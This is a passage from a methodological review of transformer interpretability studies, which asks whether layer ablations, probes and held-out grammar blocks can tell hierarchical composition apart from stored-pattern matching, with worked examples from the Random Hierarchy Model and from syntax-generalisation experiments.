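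The noise-based scores in *When Shallow Wins* are the least reliable of these results. Sahoo and colleagues calculate each score by dividing the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. They used only 50 problems. If the model solved about 61 per cent of them, as it did in their larger sample, the score of 0.34 for layer 6 represents about ten problems. Noise seemed to improve accuracy at layers 0, 18, 21 and 27. They suggest that some layers may do unhelpful processing, but chance could also explain small improvements in a sample of this size. Their published formula also sets negative scores to zero, so the negative scores for these layers must come from a different calculation.

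The noise affects the whole vector after a layer, including what earlier layers contributed, so a high score can mean that the rest of the network is sensitive to errors at that depth. Sahoo and colleagues also identify layers 20 to 28 as important because activations change most in size there. But Csordás and colleagues point out that vectors in such models normally grow with depth because every layer adds to them, so their size is weak evidence of reasoning.

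Differences in task, model, intervention and scoring thus explain much of the disagreement, but these studies vary several of them at once. Applying all five interventions to one model on one task would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method alone.

### Inputs that later layers have never received

Skipping a layer gives later layers inputs that they never received in training. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to every token in every sequence. This vector contains no information about the sequence, but the next layer may have adapted to its presence. Skipping the first layer could then ruin the predictions, even though that layer computes nothing about the input.

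Replacing a layer's update with its average over many prompts would keep the constant vector and avoid this mistake. Chen, Yan and colleagues also used averages, taken within the prompt, to avoid introducing outlying values. But an average can itself be unusual. If a layer represents G, H and I by three different vectors, their mean may not correspond to any symbol the later layers can use.

Another control, called resampling, replaces the layer's update with the one it produces on a different prompt. This is a real output of the layer, although it may not fit the rest of the sequence. A result is more convincing if skipping, averaging and resampling all identify the same layers. If only skipping does damage, unusual inputs are a likely explanation.

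### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can also make an important layer look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated for the loss. The researchers replaced the layer's activations with activations from other prompts, so the effect isn't limited to ablations that skip a layer. It also appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained it to compensate for missing parts.

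*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of Pythia-1B compensates when an individual attention head is ablated, meaning its output is replaced. Using a million tokens of text, it compared the head's direct contribution to a predicted token's logit (its raw score) with the total change in that logit after ablation. For example, if a head directly adds 2 to the correct token's logit, but removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5.

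Many heads showed such self-repair, though it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later attention or feed-forward component could have compensated. So a smaller drop than expected doesn't always mean that another component has the same information. The final normalisation, which rescales the vectors before the prediction, can also change the effect.

Researchers can control for compensation by measuring a layer's direct effect while holding the later layers' updates at their original values. Csordás and colleagues did something similar for pairs of layers by subtracting one layer's contribution from another's input without letting the change affect the layers in between. Researchers can also ablate groups of layers. If two layers each provide G to the rest of the network, skipping either one may do no harm, but skipping both removes G.

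*The Hydra Effect* also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the most likely token. Removing such a layer could make the model more confident, and sometimes more accurate, even if the layer was doing what it was trained to do. A negative importance score therefore doesn't prove that a layer is useless.

### General damage and specific roles

A large loss of accuracy can come from general damage to the model. Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, stopped the models from writing coherent text. These layers are clearly necessary, but the fall in mathematical accuracy after removing them is almost no evidence of how the models do mathematics.

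Less severe damage can still look specific to reasoning, because errors accumulate over several steps. If an ablation reduces the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 per cent, accuracy on one-step questions falls by only nine points, but accuracy on questions that need ten correct steps falls from about 90 to 35 per cent. The layer would look critical for reasoning even though the ablation harmed every step equally.

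Differences in answer length complicate Nepal and colleagues' comparison of mathematics with factual recall. Removing a layer reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by at most 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. But TriviaQA answers are short, while the mathematics problems require long solutions. The sample answers without layers 15 and 23 were still fluent, which is evidence against a complete breakdown, but removing the layers could still have made errors slightly more likely at every step. A better comparison would use tasks with equally long answers and similar accuracy before any layer is removed, where only one task requires combining results.

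The same control would help in interpreting Song and colleagues' "reasoning heads". Removing certain heads from layer 35 of Qwen 3 8B reduced accuracy on school mathematics by about 0.6. This is the model's last layer, so the heads can't pass intermediate results to later layers. They might help combine results within that layer, or they might be needed to write correct answers of any kind.

The Random Hierarchy Model can be used to predict how much accuracy should fall when a layer with a specific role is skipped. Suppose a model has reached the ceiling of 87.5 per cent accuracy in predicting the eighth token of the example grammar. If a layer's only role is to bring in information from the left half through the root, skipping it should reduce accuracy to 75 per cent, the ceiling when predicting from tokens 5 to 7 alone. A fall below 50 per cent, the ceiling when predicting from token 7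 alone, would suggest wider damage.

Accuracy could reach 75 per cent by coincidence, so the damaged model's full probabilities should also match those of an ideal predictor limited to tokens 5 to 7. In Liu's causal model, skipping layer 0 would probably do a lot of damage whether or not that layer composes anything. Researchers could skip each of the six layers in turn, compare the results with the ideal predictors for subtrees of different heights, and repeat the test with averaged and resampled updates.

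## Distinguishing hierarchical abstraction from pattern matching

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a layer supplies something the rest of the network uses. If skipping a layer removes exactly the information from the left half of a sequence, the layer may have computed that half's hidden symbols step by step, or it may have matched a stored block of tokens. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only with test sequences on which the two methods give different answers, and not every new sequence meets that condition.

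### New sequences made of familiar blocks

An eight-token grammar with two branches per symbol, $v=8$ and $m=4$ generates $8\cdot4^7=131{,}072$ sequences. Each half of a sequence is a four-token block that descends from one level-2 symbol, and there are only $8\cdot4^3=512$ such blocks. A training set of 10,000 sequences contains 20,000 blocks, so each block occurs about 39 times on average. More than 92 per cent of randomly drawn test sequences will not be in the training set, but almost all of them will consist of two blocks that are.

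A network that has stored the 512 blocks can therefore complete the right half of most new sequences about as well as tokens 5 to 7 allow. It can also use the left half if it learns which level-2 symbol each block stands for. It could learn this as 512 separate facts, since each block appears on the left about 20 times. It would then treat blocks with the same level-2 symbol alike, which is hierarchical abstraction at that level, without ever computing a level-1 symbol.

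A large grammar with $v=32$ and $m=8$ has 16,384 blocks, and each appears only 1.2 times on average in the same 10,000 training sequences. If all blocks are equally common, about 30 per cent never occur in training, and half of all new sequences contain at least one of these. The ordinary in-distribution test then becomes a fairly demanding test of composition. Liu gives neither $v$ nor $m$, so readers can't tell whether the test was this demanding.

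A stricter test leaves out a block on purpose. In the small example grammar with tokens x, y and z, the block zxxz stands for D, because D expands to GH, G to zx and H to xz. Removing the 32 sequences that contain this block leaves every rule in the training data, along with both of the pairs that form the block. Now ask a model for the token after z x x z y x z:

| Method | Treats zxxz as | Predicted eighth token |
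|---|---|---|
| Compute G and H, then D | D | x, with certainty |
| Store blocks and ignore unknown ones | No information | x or z, nearly even odds |
| Store blocks and use the most similar one | zxzz, which stands for E | z |

The third row is possible because zxzz is the only valid block that differs from zxxz in a single token, and it has a different hidden symbol.

Liu's gen-same test may be less strict. If the training data omitted only the combination of a root rule and a level-2 rule, as in the earlier example with B → DF and D → GH, every four-token block would still occur in training, and a model could pass by storing those blocks.

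### Training data that fit two rules

Studies of syntax use the same logic. They train a model on data that two rules explain equally well, then test it on data that only one of them explains. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) does this with English questions. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) to the front. Both rules move "does". But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

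In training, the model forms questions only from sentences where the rules agree. The training set also contains sentences like the second one, but the model just has to copy them, so an unfamiliar sentence form can't explain a wrong answer. A model that follows the linear rule chooses the right first word in all of the familiar questions and none of the test questions.

Early results favoured the linear rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found a strong preference for it and attributed transformers' success on syntactic benchmarks to their huge training sets. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed that such studies had stopped training too early. They trained models with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from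 below 40 per cent, when accuracy on familiar questions levelled off, to almost 90 per cent by the end of training. On a second task, putting past-tense sentences into the present, it rose from below 50 to almost 80 per cent. Very shallow and very deep models rarely succeeded on either task.

Murty and colleagues also looked for internal measurements that could predict which model depths generalise. Attention became more concentrated on a few tokens in models of every depth, and most of all in the shallow models, which never learned the hierarchical rule. A measure of how well a tree-structured computation could approximate the model was more useful, because it was highest at the depth that generalised best. Attention concentration ignores tree relations, so this result doesn't directly test Liu's score, but it is a reason to check any attention statistic against behaviour. The trees that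 best approximated each model were close to the correct syntax trees even in models that failed the generalisation test, so a close match to correct syntax isn't enough to show that a model generalises.

Later work suggests that the training objective mattered as well as the length of training. Many of the earlier failures came from models that learned to predict only the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues' models predicted every token. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, and predicting every next token was the only objective that gave good results on all of them. On English question formation, it averaged 76 per cent. The best average for any other objective was 60 per cent, after they varied the depth, width and number of heads.

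"Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees" proposes that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler explanation when a model has to account for every word, even if a linear rule is simpler for the first word of a question. The paper tests this by comparing how well different grammars balance simplicity against fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to do so in a case where a linear grammar scored better.

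Filling in hidden words was one of the less successful objectives. Liu's masked models have a similar task, so they may have learned a different solution from the causal models, rather than the same solution in a different layer. The comparison is loose, though, because Ahuja and colleagues hid only the places where an auxiliary could stand. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found that masked models could learn a tree well.

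The rule a model learns also depends on the training sentences. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that models tend to learn the hierarchical rule from sentences with a clause in the middle, such as the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, and the linear rule from sentences that add clauses only at the end. Data with little variety lead to memorisation. Only training runs in which the model fully adopted one rule were stable on the test data. An average of 76 per cent can therefore combine runs with perfect accuracy and runs that mostly fail, and Ahuja and colleagues found both kinds. Layer scores averaged over seeds could also mix different solutions.

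### Two rules in one network

One network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues attached a switch to every attention head in a trained model, usually 48 in all, and froze the original weights. They then trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on. Depending on the examples they used, they obtained very different subnetworks from the same model after 15,000 training steps:

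| Goal of the pruning | Accuracy on questions that need the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|
| None (full model) | 30% |
| Fit the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| Fit 100 questions that need the hierarchical rule | 100% |
| Fit the training data and get those 100 questions wrong | 0% |

The last subnetwork still answered all the familiar questions correctly, so it behaved exactly like the linear rule. It was first detectable at about 6,000 steps, and the hierarchical subnetwork at about 9,000, when the full model got only 5 per cent of the test questions right. Both remained for most of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule.

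Pruning could have created these subnetworks instead of finding them. With 48 switches there are $2^{48}$ possible subnetworks, and a search guided by hierarchical examples might assemble a rule from parts that the full model uses differently. The same procedure failed when Ahuja and colleagues tried it on networks with random weights, but that control isn't quite sufficient, because a random network has no useful parts to assemble. Their second experiment is more convincing. When they added 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, they couldn't find a linear subnetwork with any of 128 pruning settings. Coexistence may not be universal. In models with one head per layer, the method found neither subnetwork on average, although these models generalised better than models with four.

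A single score per layer would average over such subnetworks. If half of a layer's heads always read the previous token (0.164 on the eight-token tree) and the other half reach the causal maximum (0.170), the layer scores 0.167 whichever half determines the prediction, so the score could stay almost constant while a model switched rules. Ablating the whole layer wouldn't separate the rules either, because it removes both sets of heads.

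### Initial weights and the choice of solution

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that the size of a network's initial random weights can affect whether it learns to compose. Each of their sequences contains a number $x$ from 20 to 99, followed by two instruction tokens, both of which the model has to carry out. Instruction 1 adds 5, instruction 2 adds 1, instruction 3 subtracts 2 and instruction 4 subtracts 8.

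The training data include 15 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions. Fourteen have correct answers, and the pair (3, 4) has a deliberately wrong one, $x-6$ instead of $x-10$. The missing pair is (4, 3). Given 50 and (4, 3), a model that has learned the individual instructions should answer 40, while a model that treats the pair as the mirror image of (3, 4) should answer 44.

Models with small initial weights gave the composed answer, and models with larger ones gave the mirrored answer. With still larger weights, deep models did badly even on pairs from training. The standard deviation of the initial weights was $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to a layer. A later comparison used $\gamma = 0.5$ for large weights and $\gamma = 0.7$ for small ones. For a layer with 512 inputs, these values give standard deviations of 0.044 and 0.013.

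Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the mirrored solution as memorising, but it also uses a real regularity in the training data. Applying additions and subtractions in either order gives the same result, so the other five mirrored pairs have equal answers. The mirror rule has no exceptions in training, whereas composition has one. Their experiment is therefore another case where two competing rules could explain the data, and the mirrored answer isn't an unreasonable inference.

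Attention was structured in both solutions. In a two-layer network with the compositional solution, layer 0 carried the number to each instruction, and layer 1 brought both results to the last position. In a network that gave mirrored answers, layer 0 carried the two instructions to the last position, and layer 1 added the number. These routes come from one example input, on which the important connections were marked by hand. A score for how unevenly a layer attends to different kinds of token could be high in either network.

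The vectors distinguished the solutions better. Different inputs can have the same answer. For example, 36 with the pair (3, 3) and 30 with the pair (2, 2) both give 32. In the composing network, such inputs had nearly parallel vectors just before the last feed-forward network. This was not true in the mirroring network, so its last feed-forward network had to map many different vectors to the same answer. Comparing the vectors of inputs with equal answers is the same idea as testing invariance to synonyms.

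For the main results, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each of the two answers separately. The results therefore show what a well-chosen learning rate can achieve, which may differ from a typical run. Tests on established benchmarks gave similar results, but the models with small initial weights also had stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. These tests therefore do not separate the effects of the two changes. On COGS, a benchmark for new combinations of words and grammatical structures, both setups exceeded 99 per cent accuracy in distribution with 20,000 training examples, but their out-of-distribution accuracy differed considerably.

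Two networks with the same architecture and nearly perfect accuracy on familiar examples can solve a task in different ways. This complicates Liu's comparison of causal and masked models, because the only description of how those models were initialised is in the appendix that closely matches another study's appendix.

### The same rule in two vocabularies

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested abstraction in much larger models by expressing the same rule in two vocabularies that share no words. The rule ABBA becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other, so a stored sequence of words from one can't be reused in the other.

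The experiment used six rules for four-word patterns, with 20 sequences per rule in each of two vocabularies. Each sequence contained two complete examples of the rule and the first three words of a third. For each layer, a linear probe was trained on one vocabulary to identify the rule from the layer's update at the last word, then tested on the other vocabulary. A second probe had to identify the last word itself.

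In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rules were reportedly easiest to read from interior layers, while the results for word identity followed a different pattern. The three visible words leave only two possible rules (after AAB, the rule must be AABA or AABB), so a probe that recognised only this partial pattern would be right half the time. The baseline is therefore 50 per cent, rather than the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six rules. Higher accuracy would show that the layer also supplied information from the complete examples.

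Successful transfer between vocabularies is good evidence of abstraction, but the rules aren't hierarchical. They specify which positions have the same word, and a network can represent that without combining smaller units into larger ones. The word probe's results are also limited because its input was only what each layer added. The word may still be clearly identifiable from the full vector.

A supporting measure, the overall similarity of representations across the two vocabularies, could also have been inflated by layers encoding rule length, because that test mixed three-word and four-word rules.

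To find the heads that combine information, Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a different measure on school mathematics problems. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how well the current lengths predicted the next ones. They split this predictive information into redundancy, which is available from either head alone, and synergy, which is available only from both together. For example, whether two coin tosses match is synergistic information, because you can't tell from either toss alone. A head's score is its average synergy minus its average redundancy.

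In Qwen3 8B, high scores were concentrated in layers 11 to 23. This doesn't show that the heads in those layers combined meanings, because the measure uses the length of a vector and ignores its direction. If a head wrote G and H as different vectors of the same length, the measure wouldn't distinguish them.

The location of high scores also varied. They began earlier in the other two Qwen models, alternated between layers in Llama 3.1 8B and were spread widely in Gemma 3 12B. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that composition happens away from the outermost layers, but few plausible results would contradict this. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) is more specific, placing multi-step inference in layers 17 to 27 of a 28-layer model, based on activation sizes and how widely attention spreads. The two studies use different statistics as well as different tasks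 and models, and none of the statistics directly measures an intermediate result.

The interventions are more informative. Skipping interior layers, or subtracting their contributions from the input of later layers, tended to change later updates most. The researchers also removed heads one after another and measured accuracy on the mathematics problems. Accuracy fell faster when they removed high-scoring heads first than when they removed low-scoring ones first, and usually faster than with random removal. (They also describe a performance loss of "up to 400 percent", which cannot be a fall in accuracy.)

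This is evidence that the high-scoring heads matter for mathematics, but no experiment tested whether the model can still apply ABBA to new words without them. The evidence for abstraction and the evidence for causal importance therefore come from different tasks. The random heads also came from almost the whole network, so the high-scoring heads could matter more just because of the layers they are in. Removing random heads from the same layers would control for this.

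### Predictions for a layer in Liu's models

A transformer that has learned the Random Hierarchy Model may represent hidden symbols in a given layer and use them in later layers. It may instead rely on stored blocks or positional regularities.

| Observation | Hierarchical abstraction predicts | Pattern matching predicts |
|---|---|---|
| High specialisation score | Possible but not necessary | Possible but not necessary |
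| Score rises under a distribution shift | No particular direction | Rise or fall, depending on which inputs become more common |
| A probe can read the hidden symbol | Yes, even for blocks absent from training | Possible for familiar blocks, unreliable for absent ones |
| Vector ignores the choice of rule but responds to a new symbol | Yes, even for absent blocks | At most for familiar blocks |
| Ablation causes selective damage | Accuracy falls to the ceiling for a smaller subtree | The same, if the layer supplied stored blocks |
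| Success on held-out blocks | Accuracy close to the ceiling | Accuracy limited by shorter fragments, or systematic errors from similar blocks |

Liu reports only the first two observations for individual layers, and both are consistent with either abstraction or pattern matching. Even a rise that remained after controlling for frequency would favour abstraction only if the abstraction account had predicted a rise in advance. Liu therefore isn't justified in inferring hierarchical reasoning "rather than pattern matching" from layer 0's higher transfer score.

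Probes for hidden symbols would provide more evidence, but only if the test includes blocks that the network has never seen. The same applies to evidence from language models. Dawes and colleagues' probes worked best at around layers 25 to 35 of their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, but this doesn't show whether those layers computed the tree or received it from earlier layers.

Held-out blocks test the whole network, so locating the computation requires combining them with measurements inside it. After training without zxxz, one could compare its vector at position 4 with those of two familiar blocks:

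| Block | Level-1 symbols | Level-2 symbol | Tokens that differ from zxxz |
|---|---|---|---|
| zxxz (held out) | G, H | D | 0 |
| yxzz | I, I | D | 2 |
| zxzz | G, I | E | 1 |

All three blocks end in z, so the token at position 4 can't explain a difference between their vectors. A layer should place zxxz closer to yxzz than to zxzz if it represents level-2 symbols, but not if it represents only tokens or the two level-1 symbols separately. If later layers use the level-2 representation, replacing the vector for zxxz with the one for zxzz should change the predicted eighth token from x to z. Researchers should repeat this with many blocks, since any one comparison could give the expected result by chance.

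In Liu's causal model, layer 0 could recognise familiar blocks by looking up all four tokens, but that method would fail on zxxz. If the model still predicted x, the most natural explanation would be that it computed G and H first and combined them in layer 1 or later. That prediction would be the best behavioural evidence for composition, but it would also be evidence that composition does not happen in layer 0.

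In the masked model, the comparison should cover every layer, not just the high-scoring last one. If zxxz moved closer to yxzz in layer 2 or 3, the model would have combined the symbols in the layers with the lowest specialisation scores.
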